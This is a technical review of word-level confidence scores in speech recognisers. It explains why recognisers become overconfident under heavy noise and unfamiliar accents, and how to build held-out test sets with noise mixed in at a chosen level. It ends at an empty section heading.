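# Calibrated confidence in speech recognition under noise and unfamiliar accents

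## What a confidence score means and how recognisers produce one

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. It can usually give each word a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the word is correct. For example, a doctor might dictate "fifteen milligrams" next to a loud ventilator, and the recogniser might write "fifty milligrams" with a confidence of 0.94 on "fifty". That error alone does not prove the score wrong, because about six of every hundred words scored 0.94 should be errors. If thirty of the hundred are errors, the score is wrong, and a typist who checks only words scored below 0.9 would miss all thirty. Heavy noise and unfamiliar accents tend to cause this overconfidence because they often reduce accuracy more than confidence.

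Many people act on such scores. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, single out legal and medical transcription as high-stakes uses. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, add voice assistants and other spoken dialogue systems. They also include manual correction, where the scores direct an editor to the doubtful words. This can save the editor a lot of work. When Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *Pisets*, ran OpenAI's open recogniser Whisper on seven long Russian recordings, the roughly 5% of words with the lowest scores contained 35% of the errors, not counting words that Whisper left out.

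Developers also use the scores to select training data. They treat high-scoring transcripts like human ones and send low-scoring recordings to human annotators. Inflated scores undermine both practices, because incorrect transcripts enter the training data as correct ones and the recordings that most need human transcription are not sent to annotators.

### How recognisers give probabilities to tokens

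Most current recognisers are end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network maps audio to text. One part, the encoder, converts the audio into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch or frame. The other part, the decoder, produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes a raw score s for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

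p(y) = exp(s_y) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the top token gets a probability of 20.1 / 23.8, or 0.84. Real vocabularies are far larger; the Whisper model that Huo and colleagues tested has 51,865 tokens. The softmax confidence of a token in the transcript is the probability it gets from this formula. It takes almost no extra computation, since the recogniser calculates it anyway, but the formula only compares tokens with one another and doesn't check the chosen token against what the speaker said.

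Architectures differ in what counts as a step and what the probability depends on. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) makes a prediction for every frame from the audio alone. Its vocabulary includes a blank, meaning "no new token", and the recogniser merges consecutive repeated tokens before deleting the blanks. A transducer also works through the frames and has a blank, but it combines each frame with a summary of the tokens it has already produced.

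An attention-based encoder-decoder such as Whisper writes one token at a time instead of working frame by frame, and it has no blank. It computes each token's probability from the whole encoded recording and every token written so far. If the transcript already contains "fifty", a probability of 0.99 for "milligrams" is therefore conditional on "fifty", whether or not the doctor said "fifty". Recognisers built on a language model work the same way, except that their decoder has already been trained extensively on text and could serve as a text model by itself.

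Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and ranks them by their total log-probability, so the final transcript can include a token that was not the most probable at its step. Jia and Van hamme (2026) point out in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* that a token ranked r-th at its step cannot have a softmax confidence above 1/r, because at least r − 1 other tokens were at least as probable. Softmax confidence can therefore be too low as well as too high. For example, a token that ranked second at its step scores at most 0.5, even when beam search was right to choose it.

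Older systems had more information on which to base their scores. They used separate acoustic and language models, and their search produced a lattice, a graph of the competing words for each stretch of audio. Developers could score a word by adding up the probabilities of all the paths through it, which compared whole transcripts, whereas softmax compares tokens at a single step. They could also give a classifier the word's duration, its language-model score and the number of words competing with it. Huo and colleagues note that end-to-end systems such as Whisper produce no lattice, so these methods do not apply to them.

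### Which recognisers lead in 2026, and whether they give word scores

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If a recogniser transcribes "take fifteen milligrams at night" as "take fifty milligrams at night", it has made one substitution in five words, a WER of 20%. WER counts every word equally, so recognisers with similar scores can differ in how often they get the important words right. Zhong and Bezzam (2026) report in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* that two recognisers each had a WER near 10% on the same workplace recordings, but one preserved 87.31% of the critical values, such as file paths and phone numbers, and the other 78.81%.

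*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, with results as of 27 March 2026. On short English recordings, Cohere Labs Transcribe, an encoder-decoder, had the lowest average WER at 5.42%. Six of the ten best systems had a language model as decoder. The best transducer came tenth with 6.05%, and the best CTC system came 34th with 7.40%, only about two percentage points above the lowest WER. Transducers and CTC systems remain attractive for their speed. The best transducer processed 3,390 seconds of audio per second of computing, compared with 525 for Cohere's model.

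The trend towards language models continued in October, when NVIDIA (2026) announced Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, an audio encoder that feeds a language model. According to Diario TI's *Nvidia anuncia Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe*, the company reports an average English WER of 5.33%, the lowest among open-weight models on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's organisers have been adding test sets, so this figure may not be comparable with those from March.

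These rankings cover accuracy and speed, not confidence. The omission matters little for the 74 open systems in the March comparison, because anyone who runs the model can in principle read its token probabilities. Oneață and colleagues observe that most end-to-end architectures supply these probabilities, but the user still has to build a word score from them. Customers of a closed service depend on what the vendor returns. Word scores are not a standard feature even of open models. For example, TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026) lists word timestamps and speaker labels among that model's functions, but not word confidence.

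### From token scores to a word score

*Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which the first token of each word carries a boundary mark, so "go", "od", "mor", "ning" can only become "good morning". Getting a confidence score for each word is harder, because it requires choosing how to combine the token scores. For a word of three tokens with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the minimum is 0.60, the mean 0.82 and the product 0.51.

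Each rule gives the word score a different meaning. The product is the probability of the whole token sequence, given the audio and the preceding text. It shrinks as words get longer, so a word of four tokens at 0.95 each scores only 0.81. The minimum gives a word the score of its lowest-scoring token. Jia and Van hamme describe the mean as the expected proportion of correct tokens. It does not penalise long words, but it tends to score words too high, because a word with two correct tokens out of three is still wrong.

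Published results differ on how much the choice of rule matters. Oneață and colleagues tested the rules on four English test sets, using an encoder-decoder trained on audiobooks. Summed log-probabilities (equivalent to the product) and the minimum both separated right words from wrong ones significantly better than the mean, with no significant difference between the two. They also found that words with more tokens were more often wrong, so penalising length helps somewhat. Bondarenko and colleagues found the same ordering with Whisper. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, compared the three rules on CTC and transducer models and found that the choice made little difference to how well the scores separated right words from wrong ones. They left blanks out of the calculation so that deleted units would not affect the word scores.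 Qiu and colleagues used only the mean, and Jia and Van hamme followed them.

The main reason to use the mean is therefore convention, and the minimum or the product is the safer default for finding errors. Oneață and colleagues expressly did not test whether either gives a more accurate probability.

Whisper's word scores can be too low because the model can spell one spoken word with several token sequences. Bondarenko and colleagues give the example of "cat", which may come out as a single lower-case token, a single capitalised token, or "C" followed by "at". The probability of the spoken word is divided among these spellings. If, for illustration, the lower-case token gets 0.55, the capitalised one 0.25 and the split spelling 0.10, the word's score is 0.55, although the model has put 0.90 on some form of "cat". Transcript scoring usually ignores capitals, so any of these spellings would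 count as correct and 0.55 is too low. Bondarenko and colleagues left the correction for later work.

Whatever rule is used, only words that appear in the transcript can be given a confidence score. The scores therefore cover substitutions and insertions but not deletions, even though deletions also raise the WER.

### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match accuracy, so that about 80% of the words scored 0.8 are correct. Miscalibrated scores are usually overconfident, meaning they are higher than the observed accuracy of the words that receive them. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well the scores rank correct words above incorrect ones, regardless of their absolute values.

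Confidence scores can separate correct words from wrong ones without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. In a 100-word transcript, for example, the 80 correct words might all score 0.99 and the 20 wrong ones 0.90. A threshold of 0.95 would then catch every error without flagging any correct words. But if the scores were calibrated, only about two of the 20 words scored 0.90 would be wrong, and all 20 are. If the recogniser instead gave every word 0.80, its scores would be perfectly calibrated on this transcript but would not help find the errors.

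Jia and Van hamme's results show a milder version of the first case. Their recogniser was trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, and tested on Common Voice, short texts that volunteers read aloud. A correct token outscored a wrong one in about 85% of random pairs (chance would give 50%), but the scores differed from actual accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points (the expected calibration error). For whole words, the error was 1.67% on audiobooks and 23.84% on Common Voice. Part of the gap between the token and word errors on Common Voice probably arises because they averaged token scores to score each word, which gives a half-right word intermediate confidence.

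Different recognisers also score on different scales, so a threshold that suits one system may be useless for its replacement. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), one of the two recognisers compared generally gave lower scores than the other, and the scores also varied with the length of the utterance.

### Speech unlike the training data

Speech is in-distribution when it resembles the data used to train the recogniser, and out-of-distribution when it does not. The same terms apply to a confidence estimator, a separate model that predicts which of the recogniser's words are wrong. Speech can differ from the training data in its acoustics (noise, echo, a different microphone), its accent or dialect, or its vocabulary (drug names, product codes).

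Real recordings often mix these. Common Voice is a popular test of unfamiliar speech because its speakers have many accents, but Jia and Van hamme used only its US English recordings. The word error rate still rose from 4.6% on audiobooks to 45.8% on Common Voice, and they attribute the mismatch to differences in both the audio and the texts. So a poor result on Common Voice is not by itself evidence about accents.

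Dialect speech is also harder to score because the reference transcript may be disputable. In *Lithuanian Dialect Speech Recognition Study*, Jarašiūnas (2026) fine-tuned a transducer on 420 hours of Lithuanian telephone speech. Its WER was 41.62% on dialect speech and 10.61% on telephone recordings, though some speakers in those recordings may also have been in the training data. The dialect figure fell to 34.22% when he accepted either the dialect or the standard spelling of a word. Some of the apparent errors were therefore only differences in spelling, and counting them as errors would also have made a confidence score look worse than it was. Public tests are also starting to cover more accents. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) describes the addition of two accents to a set that already covered five.

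Noise is easier to control because an experimenter can add a known amount to a clean recording. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of speech power to noise power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. When Bondarenko and colleagues mixed speech-like and musical noise into their lectures at an SNR of 1 dB, the WER of their system with standard Whisper rose from 9% to 24%.

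Huo and colleagues ran Whisper on 400 short sentences in noise shaped to resemble speech. After discarding the obvious hallucinations, they counted the wrong tokens that had a confidence of at least 0.7. These made up 5.0% of all tokens at signal-to-noise ratios between 5 and 10 dB, and 22.4% between −18 and −15 dB, where the noise has roughly 30 to 60 times the power of the speech.

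## Why recognisers are confident about wrong words

Researchers have proposed several causes for confident errors. Mathematics or direct experiments support some of them, others rest on arguments from research on image classifiers, and the rest are conjecture. Several causes can act together on the same word.

### Training rewards ever larger probabilities

Developers usually train recognisers to minimise cross-entropy, which is −log p for each token of the reference transcript, where p is the probability the network gives to that token. This loss falls from 0.105 at p = 0.9 to 0.010 at p = 0.99. It reaches zero only at p = 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite raw scores. Training therefore keeps pushing the probability up long after the right token is the top choice.

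The network can raise the top token's probability by scaling up all its raw scores. Doubling the toy scores of 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 raises the top token's probability from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the order. If the top token is wrong on a new recording, it still gets 0.98.

Image classifiers show this pattern. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), the probabilities became more concentrated during training for both correctly and incorrectly classified test images, and a late rise in the average test loss came only from the incorrect ones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the test error of a 110-layer network fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss got worse. A developer who chooses a network only for its accuracy may therefore get less reliable probabilities. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration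 in larger networks and in those with a weaker penalty on large weights, but they say they cannot claim that either factor caused it.

In principle, cross-entropy favours accurate probabilities. If a certain sound meant "fifteen" in 80% of cases, the average loss would be lowest when the model gave "fifteen" a probability of 0.8. Overconfidence arises when a network is large enough to get nearly every training example right, because it can then keep lowering the loss by raising its probabilities. Image classifiers often reach that point, but it is less clear whether Whisper does, with about 680,000 hours of training audio. Lee and Chang (2021), in *Deep neural network calibration for E2E speech recognition system*, measured calibration errors in the components of an end-to-end recogniser and attributed them to cross-entropy. The pressure towards larger probabilities has been demonstrated,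 but its contribution to recognisers' confident errors has only been argued.

Cross-entropy also cannot be the whole explanation. Jia and Van hamme's recogniser was much better calibrated on audiobooks than on Common Voice, although its training was the same. Large probabilities do little harm to calibration when nearly every word is right, so a full explanation must also cover why they do not fall enough when errors become more common.

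### Softmax cannot answer "none of these"

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the top token a probability of 0.84, and subtracting 5 from each, to get −2, −4 and −5, leaves that probability unchanged. If strange audio lowered every token's score by the same amount, the recogniser's confidence would therefore stay the same.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up an input almost always drives a ReLU classifier's top probability towards 1. ReLUs are units that replace negative values with zero, and a network built from them eventually behaves like a linear function as the input grows, so the gaps between its raw scores almost always keep growing too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated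 Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can prevent this, because that class takes over the probability far from the training data.

These proofs apply only loosely to speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that inputs with a limited range cannot produce arbitrarily high confidence. Many recognisers also normalise their internal vectors, which limits how far the raw scores can grow, and a noisy recording is not just a clean one multiplied by a large number. The special outputs of recognisers do not mark individual words as unintelligible either. A blank in a CTC model means "no new token", and Whisper's no-speech probability applies to a whole stretch of audio.

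Recordings without speech provide more direct evidence. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of noise and other sounds, focusing in the second group on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. They trained a simple classifier on the internal values of Whisper's decoder, and in layers 10 to 28 it separated the two groups perfectly. Yet they describe Whisper's transcriptions of both groups as confident. The decoder therefore contained the information that a recording was not speech, but Whisper still produced confident output. For an unintelligible word in the middle of real speech, the claim that the lack of a "none of these" option causes the confidence still rests on argument rather than direct evidence.

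### Context fills in missing sound

Because an encoder-decoder relies on its own earlier tokens, one error can make the next more likely. *Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Turkish. The speaker said "Silahlar" ("weapons") and Whisper wrote "Selamun Aleykum" ("peace be upon you"), a common greeting. The correct first token, "Sil", was the most probable at its step, but beam search chose "S" instead. The next two correct tokens ranked fifth and seventh. The paper does not give the probabilities of the wrong tokens, so the example shows how an error can spread but not that confidence rose as it did.

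Recognisers can also produce a word from context without hearing it. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* by replacing a word's audio with silence. They compared the probability of the correct word before and after, supplying the correct preceding text both times. Across six recognisers, 33% to 49% of the single words recognised correctly in the original audio kept at least half of their probability per token. When the recognisers transcribed the edited audio without being given the preceding text, they still wrote 69% to 96% of the words and phrases that depended weakly on their own audio, compared with 2.5% to 17% of the rest.

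Sailor and colleagues caution that these words did not necessarily come from linguistic context alone. Their results also concern correct words, so they don't directly show why recognisers are confident about wrong ones. Glazer and colleagues studied errors more directly, using synthetic speech to create 700 sentences in which an unexpected word resembled a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper made the expected kind of error in 153 of them, or 22%, and Qwen2-Audio in 251, or 36%. Both systems use the same type of encoder, but Qwen2-Audio feeds its output to a large language model, so the gap probably comes from the decoder or its training. The sentences were designed to cause errors, so these percentages don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary speech.

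The link between a model's size and how often it invents text is still a conjecture. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) argues that stronger language models can produce fluent text with little basis in the sound when the audio is ambiguous or degraded. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) suggests that larger speech models invent text more often because they have stronger expectations about language. But size did not predict reliance on context in Sailor and colleagues' comparison, where the share of weakly dependent words was 37.5% for the largest model, with 24.3 billion parameters, and 48.7% for one with 3.3 billion.

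On audiobooks, Jia and Van hamme found that CTC, whose output layer does not use earlier words, was only slightly better calibrated than an attention decoder, which does use them. The average calibration error of token scores was 1.40% with CTC alone and 1.47% with the attention decoder alone. This suggests that feedback from earlier words is not the main cause of miscalibration, but they did not repeat the comparison on unfamiliar speech, where feedback could matter more. CTC can also draw on context, because its encoder can combine information from the whole recording, and Glazer and colleagues found that Whisper's bias towards expected words already arises in the encoder.

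Experiments have shown that context can replace or override sound. Context plausibly also makes recognisers confident in the resulting errors, but neither Sailor and colleagues nor Glazer and colleagues compared confidence in these errors with confidence in other errors.

### Beam search can make confidence too low

Beam search ranks whole transcripts, whereas softmax confidence applies to a single step. Suppose a recogniser gives "I" a probability of 0.55 and "ice" 0.45. After "I", the token "scream" gets 0.30, and after "ice", the token "cream" gets 0.90. The total probability is then 0.165 for "I scream" and 0.405 for "ice cream". Beam search rightly picks "ice cream", but the confidence score for "ice" stays at 0.45, even though its transcript is about two and a half times as probable as the alternative.

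A token ranked r-th can have a confidence of at most 1/r, however strongly the later words support it, which makes this worse. Jia and Van hamme found that real scores usually fall well below this cap, so the scores of correct tokens that did not rank first are systematically too low. Their recogniser was both overconfident and underconfident on audiobooks. Its token scores were off by 1.75 percentage points on average, but by 20 points in the worst group of similarly scored tokens.

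A token that is not ranked first cannot score above 0.5, and Jia and Van hamme have demonstrated the underconfidence on familiar speech. This underconfidence does not arise when a recogniser always takes the most probable token, because every chosen token then ranks first. Beam search can also pick a lower-ranked token that is wrong, as with "S" in the Turkish example, and a low score is then appropriate. Lowering all scores would therefore make the confidence more accurate for some words and less accurate for others, which is why Jia and Van hamme's own estimator uses each token's rank.

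### Noise hides sounds and accents change them

Noise can make a recogniser confident about a wrong word by removing the acoustic evidence against it. Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and, going by the surrounding text alone, "fifty" is nine times as likely as "fifteen". In a quiet room, the sound might favour "fifteen" by 50 to 1. The combined odds of "fifty" against "fifteen" are 9 to 50, so "fifty" gets a probability of 0.15 and the recogniser writes "fifteen". If a ventilator drowns out the end of the word, the sound may favour neither. The odds return to 9 to 1 for "fifty", and the recogniser writes it with a confidence of 0.90.

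That confidence may be right even though the word is wrong. If doctors say "fifty" in nine out of ten such sentences, 0.90 is the correct score, and this sentence is one of the exceptions. The score is too high if this clinic prescribes fifteen milligrams more often than the training text suggests, or if the recogniser gives context too much weight or treats random noise as evidence for "fifty".

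Accents can cause confident errors even when the recording is perfect. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like "pin" to an American. Suppose a recogniser has learned from American speech that this vowel favours "pin" by 20 to 1, and the rest of the sentence, "Can you pass me the pen?", favours neither word. The recogniser writes "pin" with a confidence of 0.95. For this speaker, the same vowel might favour "pen" by 4 to 1, so the probability of "pin" should be 0.20. The recogniser has learned a link between sound and word that is wrong for this speaker. Context can help. If the sentence were "Sign it with a pen" and the text favoured "pen" by 100 to 1, the combined odds would be 5 to 1 for "pen".

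In real recordings, noise can lead to fluent but wrong text. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a CTC model and a transducer on several types of degraded and accented speech. In one noisy recording, the transducer transcribed "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" as "things about her that look like a diamond sword". Such inventions were rare. A language model used as a judge flagged eight among the 116 most divergent transducer transcripts and one among the 185 from the CTC model.

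Sayed and colleagues also found that the two models gave different transcripts for 95.3% of recordings with noise gaps, 66.9% of clean ones and 40.8% of accented ones. This fits the idea that noise leads models to different words, while a clear but unfamiliar pronunciation leads them to the same one. However, the accented recordings averaged about 3.5 seconds, compared with 10 for the clean ones and 11 for those with noise gaps, so they contained fewer words on which the models could differ. They were also no harder overall than the clean recordings, with word error rates of 5.65% and 7.16% for the two models, against 7.86% and 7.14%. The argument for a contrast between noise and accent therefore rests on how speech works, and these figures do not settle it.

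### What recognisers encode about accent

Recognisers carry information about accent. Glazer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values of Whisper's encoder, and at layer 22 of 32 it distinguished four English accents with 97% accuracy. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) reports that accent information varies across layers in a pattern between those for speech sounds and speaker identity. This makes sense because an accent is partly systematic differences in pronunciation and partly personal habits.

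*ACES* (Parekh, 2026) examined whether the accent information inside a recogniser is tied to its errors. It tested wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser fine-tuned on audiobooks, on 700 Common Voice recordings in seven accents. The word error rate ranged from 19.4% for US speakers to 40.7% for Indian speakers. Accent was easiest to identify in the early layers, and eight directions in the third layer's internal values were enough to identify it with 96.3% accuracy.

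Parekh then added tiny, inaudible disturbances to the recordings. Disturbances designed to shift the internal values along the accent directions widened the gap between the best and worst accents from 21.3 to 31.8 percentage points. Disturbances along random directions widened it to 30.9 points, only 0.9 less. The accent directions did more damage than random ones for six of the seven accents. This difference disappeared when he shuffled the accent labels before finding the directions.

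He also tried to reduce the accent information by halving the internal values along the eight directions. The average word error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0% and the gap from 21.3 to 21.7 points, whereas the gap should have narrowed if accent were separate from the information needed to recognise words. Parekh concludes that accent and recognition cues are "deeply entangled". The changes are too small to support that, particularly with 100 recordings per accent and no control for differences in recording conditions. They do suggest that deleting accent information is not an easy fix.

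*ACES* measures errors, not confidence, so it is a conjecture that a recogniser can encode an unfamiliar accent internally and still fail to lower its confidence scores. Whisper's treatment of non-speech makes this plausible. Sayed and colleagues found a possible reason why scores stay high in noise. Near the start of their models' encoder, a classifier could identify the type of degradation with 98% accuracy, but this information had faded by the end, where the letters became easy to identify. The output layer may therefore receive information that seems to identify the letters clearly but gives little indication of how poor the audio was.

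### Confidence falls on unfamiliar speech, but often not enough

Liang and colleagues found that Whisper's average confidence was significantly lower in languages with less training data, and that its probabilities were more evenly spread over the alternatives. They ran it on about ten minutes of Common Voice speech in each of 20 languages, for which Whisper's training data ranged from 21 hours for Basque to 13,344 for German. Their results contradict some descriptions of overconfidence, which suggest that scores stay high whatever the recording.

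This shows that confidence changes with unfamiliarity, but not whether it changes enough, because Liang and colleagues did not compare the scores with accuracy. They also set Whisper's language in advance and excluded languages with a word error rate above 60%, where nonsense output with high confidence would be most likely. An unfamiliar accent in a language with plenty of training data may also affect confidence differently from a language with little training data.

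Yeo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Strategies for Diffusion-Based ASR*, studied a different type of recogniser, based on diffusion. It starts with a masked transcript and fills in tokens over several rounds, using the text on both sides of each gap. They combined Whisper's encoder with a diffusion language model and trained the recogniser on audiobooks. They then measured how many of its tokens had confidence scores above 0.90 and compared this with the result for the same language model, without the speech training, on text tasks.

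| Task | Tokens scoring above 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 94.8% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 89.2% |
| Mathematical word problems | 72.0% |
| News summaries | 44.1% |

On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, the share of high-confidence tokens dropped further but stayed above that of every text task, and so above 72%. The word error rate was about 26%, compared with about 6% on the harder audiobooks. A calibrated recogniser could produce similar numbers, so they don't prove overconfidence. If 75% of the tokens scored 0.97 on average and the rest scored 0.20, about 78% should be correct. The higher share than in text tasks doesn't prove overconfidence either. A recording has essentially one correct transcript, while a news story has many acceptable summaries, so high confidence is more often justified in speech recognition.

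On Common Voice, the normalised cross-entropy of Jia and Van hamme's word scores was −0.485, compared with 0.336 on audiobooks. A negative value means that giving every word the average accuracy as its score would have worked better. The scores were still informative, since correct words outscored wrong ones in 79% of random pairs, but their values were badly off. Huo and colleagues found that Whisper's calibration held up fairly well until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. In heavier noise it became overconfident, and tokens scored between 0.7 and 1 were wrong increasingly often.

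Confidence thus falls on unfamiliar speech, but in at least some conditions it falls too little. The evidence is strongest for severe noise. It is much weaker for accents, because Jia and Van hamme used only US speakers from Common Voice and Yeo and colleagues did not test accented speech.

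## Building test sets for noise and accent

Better evidence, especially about accents, requires test recordings that differ from the training data in a known way. A tester states the claim to be tested, divides the data, finds or makes recordings that vary little except in noise or accent, and then marks each output word right or wrong.

### State the claim first

To be testable, a claim about confidence scores should specify the speakers, the type of speech, the recording conditions and the unit that receives the score. An example is "When native Yoruba speakers dictate clinical notes in English into a phone in a quiet room, about 90% of the words this recogniser scores near 0.9 are right." "The scores work on accented speech" is too vague to test. The tester should also keep the recogniser's version and search settings constant, since both affect the scores.

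Which data to hold out for testing depends on the claim being tested. If a clinic only cares how well the confidence scores work around its own ventilators, new speakers recorded near those ventilators are enough. Testing a claim about noise in general requires types of noise that nobody used to develop the scores.

### Keep four sets apart

The test needs four sets of recordings with no overlap. One is used to train the recogniser, and another to fit a correction to its confidence scores. This correction may be a simple rescaling or a separate confidence estimator. The other two sets are used to test the result on in-distribution and out-of-distribution speech. A recogniser makes unusually few errors on its own training recordings, so a correction fitted to them would leave the scores too high on new speech. A tester choosing between several corrections should use part of the fitting set,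 because choosing on the test set makes the selected correction look better than it is.

Jia and Van hamme followed this scheme in their main experiment, training the recogniser and their confidence estimator on different parts of LibriSpeech. For noise and conversation, however, they fine-tuned the recogniser and trained the estimator on the same new corpus, so those results describe conditions that were in the training data of both. Huo and colleagues fitted and tested their correction on different corpora but made the noise for both in the same way, so they tested it on new speakers and sentences but not on a new type of noise.

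Splitting a corpus at random by recording is not enough, because it can put the same voice, room and microphone in both the training and test sets. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (He and Beigi, 2026) measured the effect on a model that identifies accents. It used L2-ARCTIC, a corpus of non-native English with 24 speakers, four for each of six first languages. The model was 100% accurate when training and test recordings shared speakers, but 81.4% accurate when the test speakers were new. A model trained on the random split was only 44.5% accurate on other corpora. These figures are for accent identification, but a confidence estimator that uses the recogniser's internal values could learn to recognise speakers in the same way.

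Test sets should cover each type of noise separately. In *Libri-Adapt*, Mathur, Kawsar and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a recogniser on clean speech and tested it with three added noises, all at 20 dB. The word error rate was 11.7% on clean speech, 17.2% with wind, 22.1% with laughter and 30.3% with rain. A confidence correction that works in wind may therefore fail in rain at the same noise level.

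AfriSpeech-200, a corpus of African-accented English, can be used to test speech recognition on accents missing from its training set. *Performant ASR Models for Medical Entities in Accented Speech* (2024) lists 1,466 training speakers, 247 development speakers and 750 test speakers. These add up to the 2,463 speakers that *AfriSpeech-200* (2023) gives for the whole corpus, so no speaker appears in two sets. The training set covers 71 accents and the test set 108, so at least 37 test accents are missing from the training set. A tester can report results for those accents separately.

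### Why "unseen" is hard to establish

A tester can keep the sets apart only if the recogniser's training data is known. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, point out that developers of large open-weight models often do not fully disclose their training data, and that it may include public test sets. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, say that Whisper did not encounter the accents in L2-ARCTIC during pretraining. That is unlikely to be strictly true, because Whisper's training set is large and English with a Spanish or Hindi accent is common.

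Test sentences can also leak into training data as text, without the audio. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a public text collection for training language models. They found the sentences from 6,873 of the 11,126 recordings in LibriSpeech's development and test sets, and from 10,388 of the 32,796 recordings in English Common Voice's development and test sets.

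To measure the effect of leaked test sentences, researchers trained language models with and without books that contained them, and built speech recognisers on both. Error rates changed little, but the recognisers gave leaked sentences significantly higher probabilities. For the largest model, when it produced punctuated text, average word probability rose by between about 0.3% and 1.3%. A leak can therefore raise confidence without a matching rise in accuracy, which would distort a calibration test. The effect here was small, but the models were trained on the text only once and were not trained on the recordings.

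Transcription habits can also leak between training and test sets. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes a recogniser trained on about 1,033 hours of speech, 502 of which came from the group that made the test set. The training and test sentences were different but followed the same transcription conventions.

New recordings are the safest way to avoid testing a model on material it was trained on. Beck and colleagues commissioned recordings for their tests, and *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) includes ten hours of newly collected speech for each of six English accents. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) tested West Frisian with 100 newly written sentences and 103 from a storybook with no electronic version online. Future models may be trained on a test set once it is published, so Beck and colleagues suggest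 keeping test sets private or replacing them regularly.

Testers who cannot make new recordings should say which known training data their test speech differs from, instead of calling it unseen. They should also report how much accuracy falls, because if it hardly falls, the test cannot show whether confidence would fall with it.

### Mixing noise at a chosen level

To add noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, the tester multiplies the noise by a factor a and adds it to the speech:

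a = √( P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10)) )

P is the average power, the mean of the squared samples. Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01, the noise has a power of 0.04, and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 5 dB. The speech must then be 10^0.5, or 3.16, times as powerful as the noise. Multiplying the noise samples by a = √(0.01 / (0.04 × 3.16)) = 0.28 reduces the noise power to 0.00316, which gives that ratio.

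Pauses can distort this calculation. If half of a recording is silent, its average power is half that of the speech itself. The formula then makes the noise too quiet, so the true ratio during speech is 3 dB higher than stated. Testers should therefore measure speech power only where someone is speaking. They should also use different noise recordings for fitting and testing.

Huo and colleagues made their noise by filtering white noise to match the average spectrum of 500 utterances, then varying its loudness to follow the average envelope of another 500. They added it to the 400 sentences of R-SPIN, a corpus from hearing research, at signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to −18 dB in 1 dB steps. Because the sentences are the same at all 29 levels, harder words cannot explain worse calibration in heavier noise. The 11,600 recordings contain only 400 different sentences, so they are much less informative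 than recordings of 11,600 different sentences would be.

This noise contains no words, so it cannot test what happens when a recogniser picks up speech from someone at the next table. Fang and colleagues used more varied sounds, including typing, babble and airport announcements, but only at 10 dB. Mixing noise into a quiet recording also leaves the voice unchanged, whereas people in noisy places speak louder and pronounce words differently. Simple mixing omits the echo of a real room and the noise suppression built into many phones.

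Real recordings include these effects. CHiME-6 contains dinner party conversations, and *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) includes about 36 hours of noisy parliamentary speech from four African countries. But the tester cannot set the noise level in such recordings, and the noise occurs alongside interruptions and spontaneous speech. Testers should therefore use mixed recordings to find the noise level at which the confidence scores fail, and real ones to check that they also fail in practice.

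### Separating accent from everything else

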